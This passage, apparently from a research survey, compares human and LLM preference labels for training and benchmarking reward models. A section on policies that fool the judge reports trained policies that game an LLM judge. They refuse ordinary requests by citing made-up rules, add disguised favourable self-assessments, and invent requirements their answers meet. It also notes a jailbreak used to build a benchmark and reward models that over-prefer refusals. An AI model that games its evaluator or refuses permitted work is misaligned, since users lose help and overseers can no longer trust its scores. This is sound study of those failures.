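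On this task, training on LLM labels lengthened summaries about as much as training on human labels did. Summaries averaged 164 characters for the RLAIF policy, 161 for the RLHF policy and 132 for the starting model. Lee and colleagues estimated that if all summaries had been equally long, raters would have preferred the RLAIF policy's summaries to the starting model's 59% of the time, and the RLHF policy's 61% of the time. Length therefore accounts for about half of the improvement with either kind of label.

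Two details of the design make the comparison slightly less reliable. The two reward models for summaries started from different versions of PaLM 2, although other tests suggest this changed their accuracy by only about a point. Lee and colleagues also used an LLM judge and a manual check of a dozen examples to choose which version of each policy to show the raters. An LLM judge therefore had some influence on the RLHF policy too, which may have made the two policies more alike.

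The result on harmlessness is harder to explain, because the LLM labels matched the human ones on only about 72% of those comparisons. If the human labels had better reflected what people consider harmless, the RLHF policy should have won. The LLM may have applied one idea of harm more consistently than the crowdworkers did. Buyl and colleagues found that the human labels in this dataset often went against every applicable principle. Their finding fits this explanation, but nobody has tested the explanation directly.

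### More accurate reward models, but no better policies

Lee and colleagues also measured how often each reward model gave the higher score to the response people had chosen, on comparisons that were not in its training data.

| Task | Trained on human labels | Trained on LLM labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 79.3% | 74.2% |
| Helpful replies | 76.0% | 67.8% |
| Harmless replies | 72.1% | 69.7% |

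The reward models trained on human labels were more accurate on every task, but the policies trained with them were no better. One reason may be that the test labels came from the same collection as the human training labels. A reward model can gain accuracy on this test by learning the habits of those annotators, which other raters may not share.

Reward model accuracy was also a poor guide to which policy raters would prefer when all the labels came from an LLM. Lee and colleagues had an LLM label the summaries once with a simple prompt and once with a detailed prompt that asked for reasoning first. The simple prompt's labels matched human labels less often (76.1% against 78.0%) but produced a more accurate reward model (77.9% against 74.2%). Raters still preferred the policy trained using the detailed prompt's labels 59% of the time, or an estimated 55% at equal length. This is a single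 pair of policies, so it shows that the less accurate reward model can produce the preferred policy, but not how often that happens.

Even a weak labeller produced a useful policy. The smallest PaLM 2 model matched human labels on only 62.7% of summary comparisons, but raters preferred the resulting policy to the starting model 68% of the time. After the correction for length, the figure was 59%, the same as with the large labeller. Many of the small model's errors came from favouring whichever summary came second, a bias that a reward model cannot learn, so its low agreement with people did less damage than one might expect.

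### Simulated annotators

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) used LLM labels for a different purpose, which was to find out cheaply which training methods work before paying for human labels. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, had it write pairs of responses to 10,000 instructions, and collected both human and LLM labels for the pairs. They then trained policies on each set of labels, using several methods. People judged the policies trained on human labels, and LLMs judged those trained on LLM labels.

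The two rankings of the methods had a Spearman correlation of 0.98, or 0.94 counting only models the researchers had trained themselves. A method that works well with simulated labels is therefore likely to work well with human ones. Because each group of policies had its own judge, the experiment can't show which labels produce the better policy.

The experiment also showed that agreement with people is not enough to make a labeller a good substitute for them. GPT-4 agreed with the human annotators 65% of the time, almost as often as they agreed with each other (66%). But its labels did not reproduce over-optimisation, an effect of human labels in which a policy keeps raising its reward-model score while its responses get worse. Over-optimisation appeared only after Dubois and colleagues replaced the single GPT-4 prompt with 13 simulated annotators, built from different models and prompts,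 and flipped a quarter of the labels at random.

Randomly flipped labels make a reward model's individual scores less accurate, and training can then push a policy toward responses that happen to score too high. An annotator who flips a quarter of labels at random would agree with itself on a second pass only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²), close to the rate at which people agree with each other. GPT-4 with a fixed prompt is far more consistent. Researchers who test a training method only on clean LLM labels may therefore overestimate how long they can safely train on human labels. The simulated labels cost $6 per 1,000, about a fiftieth of the human price.

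### Safety labels

In *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) relabelled comparisons from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. For each comparison, a small model picked the five most relevant of 100 safety rules, and Llama 3 70B scored both responses on those rules. The response with the higher average score was labelled as preferred. Li and colleagues trained reward models on 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 comparisons with either these labels or the original human ones, and repeated each run with a second random sample.

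They scored the reward models on the safety part of RewardBench and did not train policies for this comparison. The table shows the results for 5,000 comparisons.

| Test prompts | Number | LLM labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions a model should not answer | 136 | 90.1% | 72.8% |
| Dangerous requests | 100 | 98.0% | 93.0% |
| Offensive requests | 100 | 100% | 99.0% |
| Unsafe prompts from the XSTest set | 154 | 96.8% | 96.8% |
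| Safe prompts that only sound unsafe | 250 | 89.6% | 94.0% |
| Overall | 740 | 93.7% | 91.2% |

The reward model trained on LLM labels more often preferred a refusal when the request was harmful, but less often preferred an answer when the request was harmless. The same trade-off appeared with 1,000 and 2,000 comparisons. The overall score favours LLM labels partly because two thirds of the test prompts call for a refusal. If the two kinds of prompt counted equally, human labels would lead by 0.2 points with 1,000 comparisons and 0.5 with 2,000, and trail by 0.8 with 5,000. With only two runs each, these gaps are too small to give either source a clear advantage.

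The instructions may matter more here than whether a person or an LLM followed them. The rules were all about safety, whereas many of the human labels in HH-RLHF record which reply was more helpful. In a separate test on 1,000 new comparisons, the overall score was 93.4% when GPT-4 chose the better response without rules and 95.1% when it used the five selected rules. That 1.7-point gap between two ways of using an LLM is larger than the 1.2-point gap between human and LLM labels on 1,000 HH-RLHF comparisons. LLM labels also need not cause excessive refusal. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), LLM grading against detailed rules achieved a good balance between safety and usefulness compared with a baseline that used human safety data.

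### What the same money buys

A developer with a fixed budget must choose between a few human labels and many LLM labels. Banerjee and colleagues compared the two at equal cost, using their estimates of $1.30 per human-labelled comparison and one to two cents per synthetic one. They trained three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Olmo 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5) on helpfulness and on summaries of Reddit posts.

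They first fine-tuned each model on the chosen responses, then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the policy itself to make chosen responses more probable relative to rejected ones. They did not train a reward model, so the results concern how useful the data is for training a policy and may not carry over to reward models.

The models and training settings were the same for both sources, but the prompts, responses and number of comparisons differed. The human-labelled data came from existing datasets, mainly HelpSteer3 for helpfulness and OpenAI's Reddit comparisons for summaries. For the synthetic data, the 8-billion-parameter model Tulu 3 wrote the prompts and responses, and Qwen 3 32B labelled them. A third model, gpt-oss-20b, then compared each policy's responses to 2,048 test prompts with reference responses.

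On helpfulness, synthetic data produced most of its improvement within the first $200 to $400. Further spending helped little, and Olmo's win rate fell from 87.6% to 79.4% at $1,000 as more of its responses stopped mid-sentence. The same budgets bought only 76 to 769 human comparisons, which hardly improved the models. With $13,000 of human data (10,000 comparisons), Llama and Qwen did better than they had with any amount of synthetic data, but Olmo did not.

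The $13,000 human budget is 33 to 65 times the $200 to $400 budget, though Banerjee and colleagues describe it as roughly two orders of magnitude larger. They tested no helpfulness budget between $1,000 and $13,000, so human data may have caught up well below $13,000.

Human data never matched synthetic data for training models to summarise. Llama's best win rate was 59% with human data and 72% with synthetic data. Qwen could already summarise before training, but its win rate fell from 41% to 20% after 230 human comparisons, recovered after about 6,000, and reached only 53% after 12,000. A small training set may have disrupted this skill before there was enough data to improve it.

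### Price, labels and responses

Price explains much of the helpfulness result. One hundred dollars buys about 9,800 synthetic comparisons, nearly as many as the 10,000 human comparisons in the $13,000 set. For Llama and Qwen, those human comparisons produced better results than any synthetic set, including one with about 98,000 comparisons. Synthetic data did better at small budgets because the same money bought many more comparisons, not because each one taught the models more.

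Using fewer LLM votes per pair could widen the price gap further. Banerjee and colleagues spent $1,068 on the synthetic helpfulness data, and $1,053 of that went on judging because Qwen 3 voted 32 times on each pair. A single vote matched the majority about 92% of the time and would have cut the price of a comparison from about one cent to a twentieth of a cent. The overall picture is the same for any assumed human price from $1.00 to $1.60.

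On summaries, human data did worse even when the number of comparisons was similar, so price cannot be the whole explanation. The cause may be the summaries rather than the labels. The human-labelled summaries came from a dataset published in 2020, and the models of that time probably wrote worse summaries than Tulu 3. Banerjee and colleagues fine-tuned the policies on the chosen summaries, so weak summaries would limit a policy even if every label were right. Lee and colleagues kept OpenAI's Reddit summaries and changed only the labels, and the two policies did equally well. This suggests that much of the gap between human and synthetic data came from the responses.

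Human-labelled datasets also differed greatly in how well they worked. HelpSteer3, in which annotators followed explicit guidelines, worked best. Anthropic's data came second, even though the test prompts and reference responses came from it. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), which infers preferences from the scores of Reddit comments, left all three models worse than before training. Banerjee and colleagues blame the preferences, since a comment's score also reflects its humour and how many people saw it. But Lee and colleagues had also tried SHP, and once they corrected for length, neither human nor LLM labels led to meaningful improvement, so forum comments may be poor examples for an assistant regardless of who labels them.

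### An LLM judge as the evaluator

A win rate from an LLM judge can favour policies trained on LLM labels even when the judge usually agrees with people. Suppose people find two policies equally good, so each wins half of the comparisons. The judge reverses 20% of the people's choices for the policy trained on human labels, but only 5% of their choices for the one trained on LLM labels. It agrees with people on 87.5% of comparisons, yet gives the policy trained on LLM labels a win rate of 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 57.5%. The size of the error depends on how the disagreements are divided between the policies, so it can't be calculated from the overall agreement rate alone.

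Banerjee and colleagues used an LLM evaluator from a different company than the model that labelled the data, and it agreed with two of the researchers about as often as the two agreed with each other. But they did not report agreement separately for policies trained on human and on synthetic data, and the 50 comparisons they checked per task would be too few to reveal a moderate bias toward either group. A second LLM judge gave similar verdicts, but this is only weak evidence against bias because LLM judges tend to share preferences.

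The evaluator's instructions may also have given synthetic data an advantage on summaries. The evaluator had to check format and conciseness first, and use accuracy and coverage only to choose between summaries that passed. Policies trained on synthetic data wrote summaries averaging 92 tokens, against 213 for those trained on human data. Banerjee and colleagues treat the shorter responses as evidence that length does not explain the synthetic advantage. This is reasonable for helpfulness, where an LLM judge might favour a long answer, but the instructions for summaries favoured short ones.

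Evaluator bias cannot explain the results at small budgets. With up to $1,000 of human data, Olmo and Llama had summary win rates near zero, while Llama reached 72% with synthetic data. The 13-point gap between Llama's best results with human and synthetic data is less certain. The evaluator disagreed with the two researchers on 22% and 34% of summaries, so if it favoured synthetic data in most of these disagreements, human raters might see little difference.

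### Policies that fool the judge

Evaluating a policy with an LLM judge is riskier when the policy was trained against a similar judge. Developers can use a judge's scores directly as the reward, without a reward model. Lee and colleagues tried this with their smallest labeller, and raters preferred the resulting policy to the one trained with a reward model 60% of the time. They suggest one advantage is that the judge doesn't become outdated as the policy changes, whereas a reward model trained on the starting model's responses can. But training directly on the judge's scores also gives the policy many chances to learn to produce what the judge overrates.

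Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested this without human labels. They treated a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the source of correct labels and trained smaller Qwen 3 judges on its scores. Some of these judges reasoned before giving a score, and others gave it immediately. The researchers then trained policies against the smaller judges, using the same training prompts throughout, and had gpt-oss-120b score the policies' responses to 1,000 held-out prompts.

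Nearly every policy ended up with almost the highest possible score from the small judge it had trained against. The large judge's scores depended on how the researchers had trained the small one.

| Small judge | Agreement with the large judge (Krippendorff's alpha) | Large judge's final scores for the policy |
|---|---|---|
| 14B parameters, no reasoning | 0.88 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, given written criteria | 0.90 | Low |
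| 8B, reasoning learned without the large judge's examples | 0.86 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning copied from the large judge | 0.86 | High |
| 8B, reasoning copied from the large judge | 0.89 | High |

Agreement on a fixed set of responses did not predict which judges would train a policy that the large judge scored highly. Of two judges with an alpha of 0.86, one trained a policy that scored highly and the other did not. The judges that produced high-scoring policies had been trained on the large judge's written reasoning as well as its scores.

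Liu, Yu and colleagues read 100 responses from one of the high-scoring policies, trained from Llama 3.1 8B, and found that it had learned to manipulate the judge. It refused ordinary requests, such as one for a short essay on good habits, by citing a rule it had made up. It then added its own favourable assessment of the refusal, laid out so that the judge might not recognise it as part of the response. The researchers changed the judge's instructions several times, and even described the trick in them, but it still worked on the large judge. A small judge that copies the large one's reasoning probably copies its weaknesses too, so the same trick works on both.

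The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark where GPT-4.1 compares responses with those of a reference model, this policy won 89.6% of creative-writing comparisons, ahead of Gemini 2.5 with 85.2%. The policies trained from two Qwen models did worse. Another Llama policy, trained with a judge that compared responses in pairs, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, close to OpenAI's o3. Its responses included made-up requirements that its own answer met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as the user's.

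The study can't show whether human labels would have prevented this, since a policy can also exploit a reward model trained on human labels. But human evaluators would probably have noticed it, since Movva and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena users tend to vote against refusals. The risk is also smaller in experiments like Banerjee and colleagues', because DPO trains on a fixed set of responses, so the policy can't find ways to exploit the judge by trial and error. If a policy was trained against an LLM judge, a high score from another LLM judge is weak evidence of quality until people have read some of the policy's responses.

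### Using human labels to guide LLM labels

Simply pooling human and LLM labels has not helped so far, though some combination might work better than either alone if people and LLMs make different mistakes. Lee and colleagues trained a reward model for summaries on both sets of labels. Raters preferred the resulting policy to the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for the policy trained with human labels alone, and the difference could be due to chance.

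Banerjee and colleagues also tested mixtures of human and synthetic data, spending $13,000 on each and putting 95 to 99% of it into human data. Even at 99%, the $130 left for synthetic data bought about 12,700 helpfulness comparisons, while the $12,870 for human data bought 9,900. The mixtures did worse than the better single source in nearly every case. Llama's win rate on summaries was 52 to 56% with a mixture, lower than with either source alone.

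In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues at Skywork AI (2025) used human and LLM labels for different purposes. They started from public comparisons, many of which had unreliable labels, and worked through about a million of them in eight rounds. In each round, annotators carefully labelled a small set and LLMs labelled a larger one. The team trained a reward model on the LLM labels and tested it on the human ones to find its weak spots.

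The number of similar comparisons that the LLMs labelled next depended on how well the reward model did on each human-labelled comparison. If p is the probability that it gave to the human's choice, the team retrieved k similar comparisons, where

k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5, and k = 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, if p > 0.5.

Each comparison that the reward model got wrong therefore added eight similar ones for the LLMs to label, one with p = 0.6 added four, and one with p = 0.95 added one. The LLMs' prompt included similar comparisons with human labels as examples. Several LLMs voted, to limit the influence of any one model's bias. A few human labels could thus direct many more LLM labels to the cases where the reward model was wrong or uncertain.

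The team then processed tens of millions more comparisons without any new human labels. They kept an existing label if it matched the reward model's preference, and otherwise mostly used the LLMs to relabel the comparison. This saves a lot of money, but it leaves an error unchecked if the original label and the reward model share it. The risk is considerable because the team had put the comparisons with human labels into the first stage, so most of the existing labels in the second stage came from LLMs or other automatic methods.

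Liu, Zeng and colleagues tested parts of the method in the first round, measuring reward models by their average score on several benchmarks. The score rose by 0.1 points, which could be chance, when LLMs alone decided which additional comparisons to keep, and by 2.3 points when people decided. Showing the LLMs similar human-labelled examples raised the score 0.9 points above the result for LLMs alone. The prompts came from the same pool, but each method kept different comparisons, so the labels were not the only difference.

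A second test varied what the annotators had to work with. The starting reward model scored 71.0.

| What annotators could use | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and both responses | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| Also LLM-written notes on the task and what a good answer needs | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| Also search engines, LLM assistants and tools for running code | 74.2 | +3.2 |

Each condition used a different set of comparisons, and the choice of set alone could change the score by up to 0.6 points. The 0.4-point gain from unaided annotators is therefore hard to distinguish from no gain, or from the 0.1-point gain from LLMs alone. Most of the benefit came from annotators who could check facts, run code and consult other models. The "human" labels that guided the LLMs thus came partly from LLMs, although annotators had to make the final decision themselves.

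The finished dataset had 26 million comparisons. Without this selection, adding 12 million comparisons to an early version of the data brought no improvement over the starting reward model. The best reward model trained on the 26 million comparisons had 8 billion parameters and averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, while the best earlier open model had 70 billion parameters and averaged 73.8. The team also reversed the labels on the 14 million comparisons they had discarded and trained on those too, which raised the average to 88.6. Many of the discarded labels were therefore probably wrong, not just uninformative.

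Liu, Zeng and colleagues did not get satisfactory results from fully automatic selection. They could not afford to try the strongest reasoning models available in 2025, so newer LLM judges might need less human guidance. The gains extend to human preferences. On a benchmark of 16,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the 26 million comparisons agreed with the voter 77.3% of the time, compared with 64.2% for the 70-billion-parameter model and 67.7% for GPT-4o as a judge.

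## Where reward-model benchmarks get their correct answers

Liu, Zeng and colleagues averaged scores from seven benchmarks, only one of which takes its correct answers from Chatbot Arena votes. The others use program tests, known solutions, LLM judges or responses that researchers deliberately made worse. A reward model can do well on benchmarks that use one of these sources and poorly on those that use another.

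Each benchmark item has a prompt, a response marked "chosen" and at least one marked "rejected". The benchmark score is the share of items on which the reward model scores the chosen response highest, by any margin. With two responses per item, random guessing gives 50% on average.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses three rejected responses for most items, which lowers the accuracy of random guessing to 25% and makes the test harder. If a model beats each rejected response 90% of the time, and the three results are independent, it ranks the correct response first in only 0.9³ = 73% of items.

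The four benchmarks below mix several sources of reference labels. The table lists their main ones.

| Benchmark | Part | What decides the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Chat | GPT-4 scores or models' win rates, then a manual check |
| RewardBench | Code | One program works and the other has a bug |
| RewardBench 2 | Factual accuracy | GPT-4o and Claude agree, with spot checks |
| RewardBench 2 | Precise instructions | A program checks the response |
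| RM-Bench | Chat | Researchers had an error inserted, and people confirmed it |
| PPE | Human preference | A Chatbot Arena user's vote |
| PPE | Correctness | Program tests or known answers |

### LLM labels checked by people

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) was the first widely used benchmark for reward models, with 2,985 comparisons. Some of its chat items pair a strong model's answer with a weak model's. In one set, the chosen answers came from GPT-4 Turbo, which won 97.7% of its comparisons on AlpacaEval, and the rejected ones came from Alpaca 7B, which won 26.5%. The MT-Bench items use GPT-4's scores out of ten. The easiest pairs have an answer scored 10 and one scored 1, and the hardest have one scored 7 or 8 and one scored 5 or 6.

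The researchers then checked every pair by hand and threw out about 10% of the MT-Bench items. In the hardest set, the answers differed mostly in length and other matters of style, and the researchers accepted GPT-4's choice if there was some reason for it. This removed clear mistakes but could leave GPT-4's bias toward long answers in the labels. The hardest set has only 37 items, so it can barely affect the overall score.

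For factual accuracy, Malik and colleagues had GPT-4o sort responses into accurate and inaccurate ones, then had Claude 3.7 Sonnet pick the most accurate response from each set of four. They discarded the roughly 30% of items on which the two models disagreed. This catches errors that only one model makes, but not cases where both make the same mistake. It probably also removes many of the hardest items. In the mathematics and safety parts, people checked every item.

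Some newer benchmarks still use LLM labels. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) covers long research reports and takes its labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini, with human verification. Its developers acknowledge that testing LLMs against LLM labels could be circular, but reply that neither judge is among the 19 models they tested. This means no judge is tested against its own labels, but the tested models may still share the judges' preferences. The human check matters more than this exclusion, but it is difficult because the developers kept only pairs whose scores differed by at most ten points out of 100.

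### Responses made worse on purpose

Researchers can avoid asking which response is better by adding errors to one of them. For *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o answer factual questions, then used a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its usual rules, to make it add errors to its answers. Annotators checked that the original was correct and the altered version was wrong, and fewer than 200 of the 519 questions passed.

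The error in a wrong answer can be very small. One correct answer explains that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong version changes "superposition" to "entanglement". A reward model gave the correct answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. It gave 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong answer.

To test for this, Liu, Yao and colleagues produced each response in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with markdown. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the best model on their benchmark, chose the correct response 89.0% of the time when it was the more elaborate one and 74.7% when the styles matched. When the wrong response was more elaborate, accuracy fell to 46.6%, slightly worse than guessing. A labeller's taste for length can't affect these results, because the researchers fixed the correct answer before changing the style.

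The drawback of artificial errors is that they may be easier to spot than natural ones. Malik and colleagues tried both kinds in their factual items and found that natural errors were harder for reward models. They kept some artificial errors because there were too few natural ones.

### Checkable answers

Using program tests or known solutions also keeps the labeller's taste out of the labels, but the right and wrong responses can still differ in ways unrelated to correctness. RewardBench's mathematics items pair a reference solution with a wrong solution by a version of GPT-4. One reward model chose the right solution only 4.3% of the time and another 8.7%. Random choice would score about 50%, so these two models were probably responding to the difference in style between the sources.

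*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by taking right and wrong responses from the same model. Its benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), uses five existing tests of general knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and instruction following. Four models each answered up to 500 prompts from each test, 32 times per prompt. The researchers dropped prompts that a model always got right or always got wrong, and most of those with fewer than 10% or more than 90% correct responses. This left 2,555 prompts with 32 responses each, or 81,760 responses labeled correct or incorrect. To measure a reward model's accuracy, they drew five pairs per prompt, each with one correct and one incorrect response.

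### Human votes in PPE

The other part of PPE has 16,038 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, labelled by 6,120 people. The responses come from 20 models, and the prompts are in more than 121 languages. Frick and colleagues did not use LLM judges for labelling, to avoid the judges' biases, and they excluded ties when calculating accuracy.

A rule that always picks the longer response agrees with 59.8% of these votes but scores only 46% on the correctness part. Each comparison has only one person's vote, so even an ideal reward model would fall well short of 100% agreement.

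### Which scores predict better policies

A benchmark is most useful if its scores predict how good a policy trained with the reward model will be. Frick and colleagues tested this with nine reward models. Llama 3.1 8B wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model scored them. For each reward model, they paired the highest-scoring response to each prompt with one of random rank, then trained a copy of Llama on the pairs with DPO, the method Banerjee and colleagues used. They put the nine policies on Chatbot Arena for six days, along with three Llama models without this training, and collected 12,190 votes.

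| Reward model | Accuracy on human votes | Accuracy on correctness | Arena score of its policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 69% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 62% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B | 62.1% | 60% | 1204 |
| OffsetBias | 59.1% | 64% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM | 60.6% | 61% | 1189 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 61% | 1176 |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 56% | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B | 61.0% | 63% | 1173 |
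| Nemotron-4-340B | 59.3% | 61% | 1172 |

The original Llama 3.1 8B scored 1178, so four of the nine reward models brought no visible improvement. Each Arena score has a margin of error of about ten points. The best policy scored 44 points above the worst, which on the Arena's usual scale means it would win about 56% of votes between the two.

Frick and colleagues found that accuracy on human votes was the best predictor of the Arena score. In the table, the correlation is 0.71 for human votes and 0.60 for correctness. With only nine reward models, that difference could easily be due to chance. Without the two Athene models, both correlations fall to about 0.3.

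Human votes had an advantage because the benchmark votes, most of the training prompts and the final votes all came from Chatbot Arena. A reward model that had learned what Arena users like, including the style they prefer, would do well on both the benchmark votes and the final votes. When the researchers adjusted the Arena scores for style, the human-vote part of the benchmark predicted them slightly less well, while the correctness part predicted them as well as before. The experiment therefore supports using human votes to predict what similar users will prefer, but it did not test whether human votes predict which policies are more accurate.

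How closely a reward model reproduced the human ranking of models was almost no use for predicting the quality of the policy trained with it. Skywork-Gemma-2-27B had the lowest accuracy on single votes but ranked the 20 models almost exactly as people did, with a Spearman correlation of 0.95. The policy trained with it was no better than the original Llama. This makes sense because during policy training a reward model scores competing responses from one model, and ranking different models correctly in general doesn't help it do that.

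RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the Arena results. This is weaker evidence against RewardBench than it seems, because Frick and colleagues had picked reward models that already scored well on it, and a test can stop distinguishing between the best models while still identifying poor ones.

Malik and colleagues found such a pattern on their own benchmark. They trained policies against 17 reward models with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and tested the policies on nine tasks. The starting model averaged 54.1 on these tasks. Nine reward models that suited the policy scored between 49.8 and 68.7 on the benchmark, but the policies trained against them all averaged between 59.5 and 60.7 on the tasks. Three much weaker reward models produced worse policies. The reward model with the highest benchmark score, 72.9, produced a policy that averaged only 54.5. That reward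 model was built from a different model than the policy, and the others with this mismatch also produced poor policies.

Benchmark scores are a better guide when a reward model only selects responses than when it is used for training. Malik and colleagues had a model write 16 responses to each prompt and let each of 113 reward models pick one. The quality of the selected responses correlated at 0.87 with the benchmark score. Liu, Yao and colleagues report that RM-Bench scores correlated at 0.55 with the results of PPO training, against 0.21 for RewardBench scores. With only four reward models, neither correlation is statistically distinguishable from zero.

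### Different labels, different rankings

Several reward models rank differently when the reference labels change. ArmoRM led RewardBench with 89.0%, ahead of Eurus-RM-7B (81.6%) and Starling-RM-34B (81.4%). On PPE's human votes, the order was reversed, with Starling at 62.9%, Eurus at 62.0% and ArmoRM at 60.6%.

Nemotron-4-340B shows how length can cause such a reversal. On RM-Bench, it scored 69.5% overall, against 67.1% for InternLM2-7B, and 56.1% against 45.1% when the wrong response had the more elaborate style. On human votes, InternLM2-7B was ahead by almost three points, and Nemotron did no better than always picking the longer response. But when users had preferred the shorter response, Nemotron matched their choice 62.7% of the time, more than any other reward model or LLM judge in the test, while InternLM2-7B matched it 45.8% of the time. Length apparently affected Nemotron's scores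 less than it affected the voters' choices, which helps on RM-Bench, where length is irrelevant, and hurts on human votes, where the longer response often wins.

LLM judges also look stronger on some labels than on others. The group of judges that Liu, Zeng and colleagues used for labelling scored 75.7% on PPE's human votes and 89.6% on its correctness labels. A reward model they trained from Qwen 3 8B scored 70.6% and 75.1%, so the judges led by 5.1 points on human votes and 14.5 points on correctness.

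Correlations between benchmarks can hide these differences. Malik and colleagues report a correlation of 0.89 between RewardBench 2 scores and accuracy on PPE's human votes across their 17 reward models. But three of these were very poor models, included as a contrast, that almost any test would put last. Among the other 14, RewardBench 2's correlation with human votes is only 0.46, while its correlations with RM-Bench and PPE's correctness part are still about 0.8. Benchmarks with objective answers thus rank competent reward models similarly to one another but rather differently from human votes.

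None of this isolates the effect of the labeller, because the benchmarks also differ in their prompts and responses. Isolating it would require scoring the same reward models on the same pairs, once with human labels and once with LLM labels. RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and PPE do not include this comparison, and no other benchmark appears to.

The closest attempt is a side result in RewardBench, where Lambert and colleagues scored models on MT-Bench comparisons against GPT-4's labels and against human labels. The 20 models with the best averages on older test sets all agreed more with GPT-4 than with humans, by 5 to 13 points. Some models also ranked differently depending on the labels. For example, Eurus-RM-7B was ahead of FsfairX with GPT-4's labels (82.2% to 80.8%) and behind it with human labels (69.6% to 71.2%). The paper does not state whether the two sets contain the same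 pairs. Random variation between human voters would also lower every model's agreement with them, so the gap does not prove that the models share GPT-4's biases.

For *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025), three doctoral students in computer science each relabelled the same 50 RewardBench items, taken from those that the ten best reward models most often got wrong. The majority agreed with the benchmark's label on 98% of the items, so the reward models were nearly always wrong, rather than the labels. But most RewardBench items have a definite right answer, so a check of 50 can't show how far human and LLM labels differ on matters of taste. MultiPref would be better suited to that, since people and GPT-4 Turbo have labelled the same 10,000 comparisons.

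## How an LLM-judge audit can miss a reward model's bias

Audits depend on their reference labels as much as benchmarks do. People's choices are the natural standard for how much a reward model should favour a feature such as length or flattery. But testing each new feature requires new human votes, so an auditor may use an LLM judge instead. If the judge shares the reward model's bias, the audit will miss most of that bias.

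### How a shared bias cancels

Suppose an auditor has a set of counterfactual pairs for one feature. Let m be the share of pairs in which the reward model prefers the version with more of the feature, and let h and j be the same shares for people and for the judge. The reward model's bias relative to people is m − h. Without human labels the auditor can calculate only m − j, and

m − j = (m − h) − (j − h).

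The audit therefore subtracts the judge's bias, j − h, from the reward model's bias. If the judge's preferences match people's, the result is correct. The reward model's bias looks smaller if the judge is biased in the same direction and larger if the judge is biased in the opposite direction.

The two examples below are invented, but their rates resemble those Bharadwaj and colleagues found for flattery. LLM judges preferred the flattering response in about 75 to 85% of pairs, while people preferred it in about half.

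| | Example 1 | Example 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model's rate (m) | 80% | 50% |
| People's rate (h) | 45% | 50% |
| Judge's rate (j) | 75% | 80% |
| Reward model's bias (m − h) | +35 points | 0 |
| Judge's bias (j − h) | +30 points | +30 points |
| Result of the audit (m − j) | +5 points | −30 points |

In the first example, a 35-point bias looks like a 5-point one, so the auditor would probably approve the reward model. In the second, the reward model chooses the feature exactly as often as people do but seems to under-reward it by 30 points. A developer who trusted that result might retrain the model to reward the feature more, and so create a bias.

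A judge can also favor a feature less than people do. For example, if an audit used the DSArena judges as its standard, a reward model that matched DSArena's users would appear to favor figures 13 points too much.

The auditor can't tell from m and j which case applies. If the reward model's rate is 80% and the judge's is 75%, the human rate could be 75%, 45% or 20%. To find out, the auditor needs human labels on at least some of the pairs, and can then combine them with the judge's labels on the rest.

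### What 100 pairs can detect

Bharadwaj and colleagues used 100 pairs per feature, so chance alone can move the measured gap by several points. The margins of error here are calculated on the assumption that, once each labeller's overall rate is known, one labeller's choice on a pair doesn't help predict the other's.

In the first example, the gap between the reward model and people is 35 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 22 to 48, so an audit with human labels would clearly detect the bias. The gap between the reward model and the judge is 5 points, with an interval of about −7 to +17, so an audit with the judge's labels could not distinguish it from zero. That would be true even if the reward model and the judge differed on only five pairs, all in the same direction, because chance would produce such a one-sided split about 6% of the time.

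The false alarm in the second example would look much more convincing. Its interval runs from about −43 to −17 points, so the auditor would report a statistically significant fault in a reward model that has none.

As a rule of thumb, 100 pairs will detect a gap of 20 points about four times in five. A judge that shares half of a 35-point bias leaves a gap of 17.5 points, which a 100-pair audit would miss about a quarter of the time. Detecting the 5-point gap with the same reliability would take around 1,100 pairs. But the extra pairs would only give a more precise estimate of the gap between the reward model and the judge, which really is 5 points and is the wrong quantity to measure.

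### Equal rates and single pairs

Even a correct comparison of rates can miss disagreement on single pairs, which is why Bharadwaj and colleagues reported a miscalibration rate as well as skew. A judge can distort that rate too. With two responses and no ties, the reward model disagrees with people on a pair if it differs from the judge or the judge differs from people, but not if both happen, because the two differences then cancel. So

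model–people disagreement = model–judge disagreement + judge–people disagreement − 2 × (share of pairs with both).

Suppose the reward model disagrees with the judge on 10% of pairs, which looks reassuring, but the judge disagrees with people on 30%. The reward model then disagrees with people on between 20% and 40% of pairs. The figure is 20% if the model disagrees with the judge only on pairs where the judge disagrees with people, and 40% if it does so only on pairs where the judge agrees with people. If the model is equally likely to disagree with the judge on both kinds of pairs, the figure is 34%.

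### An automated search for biases

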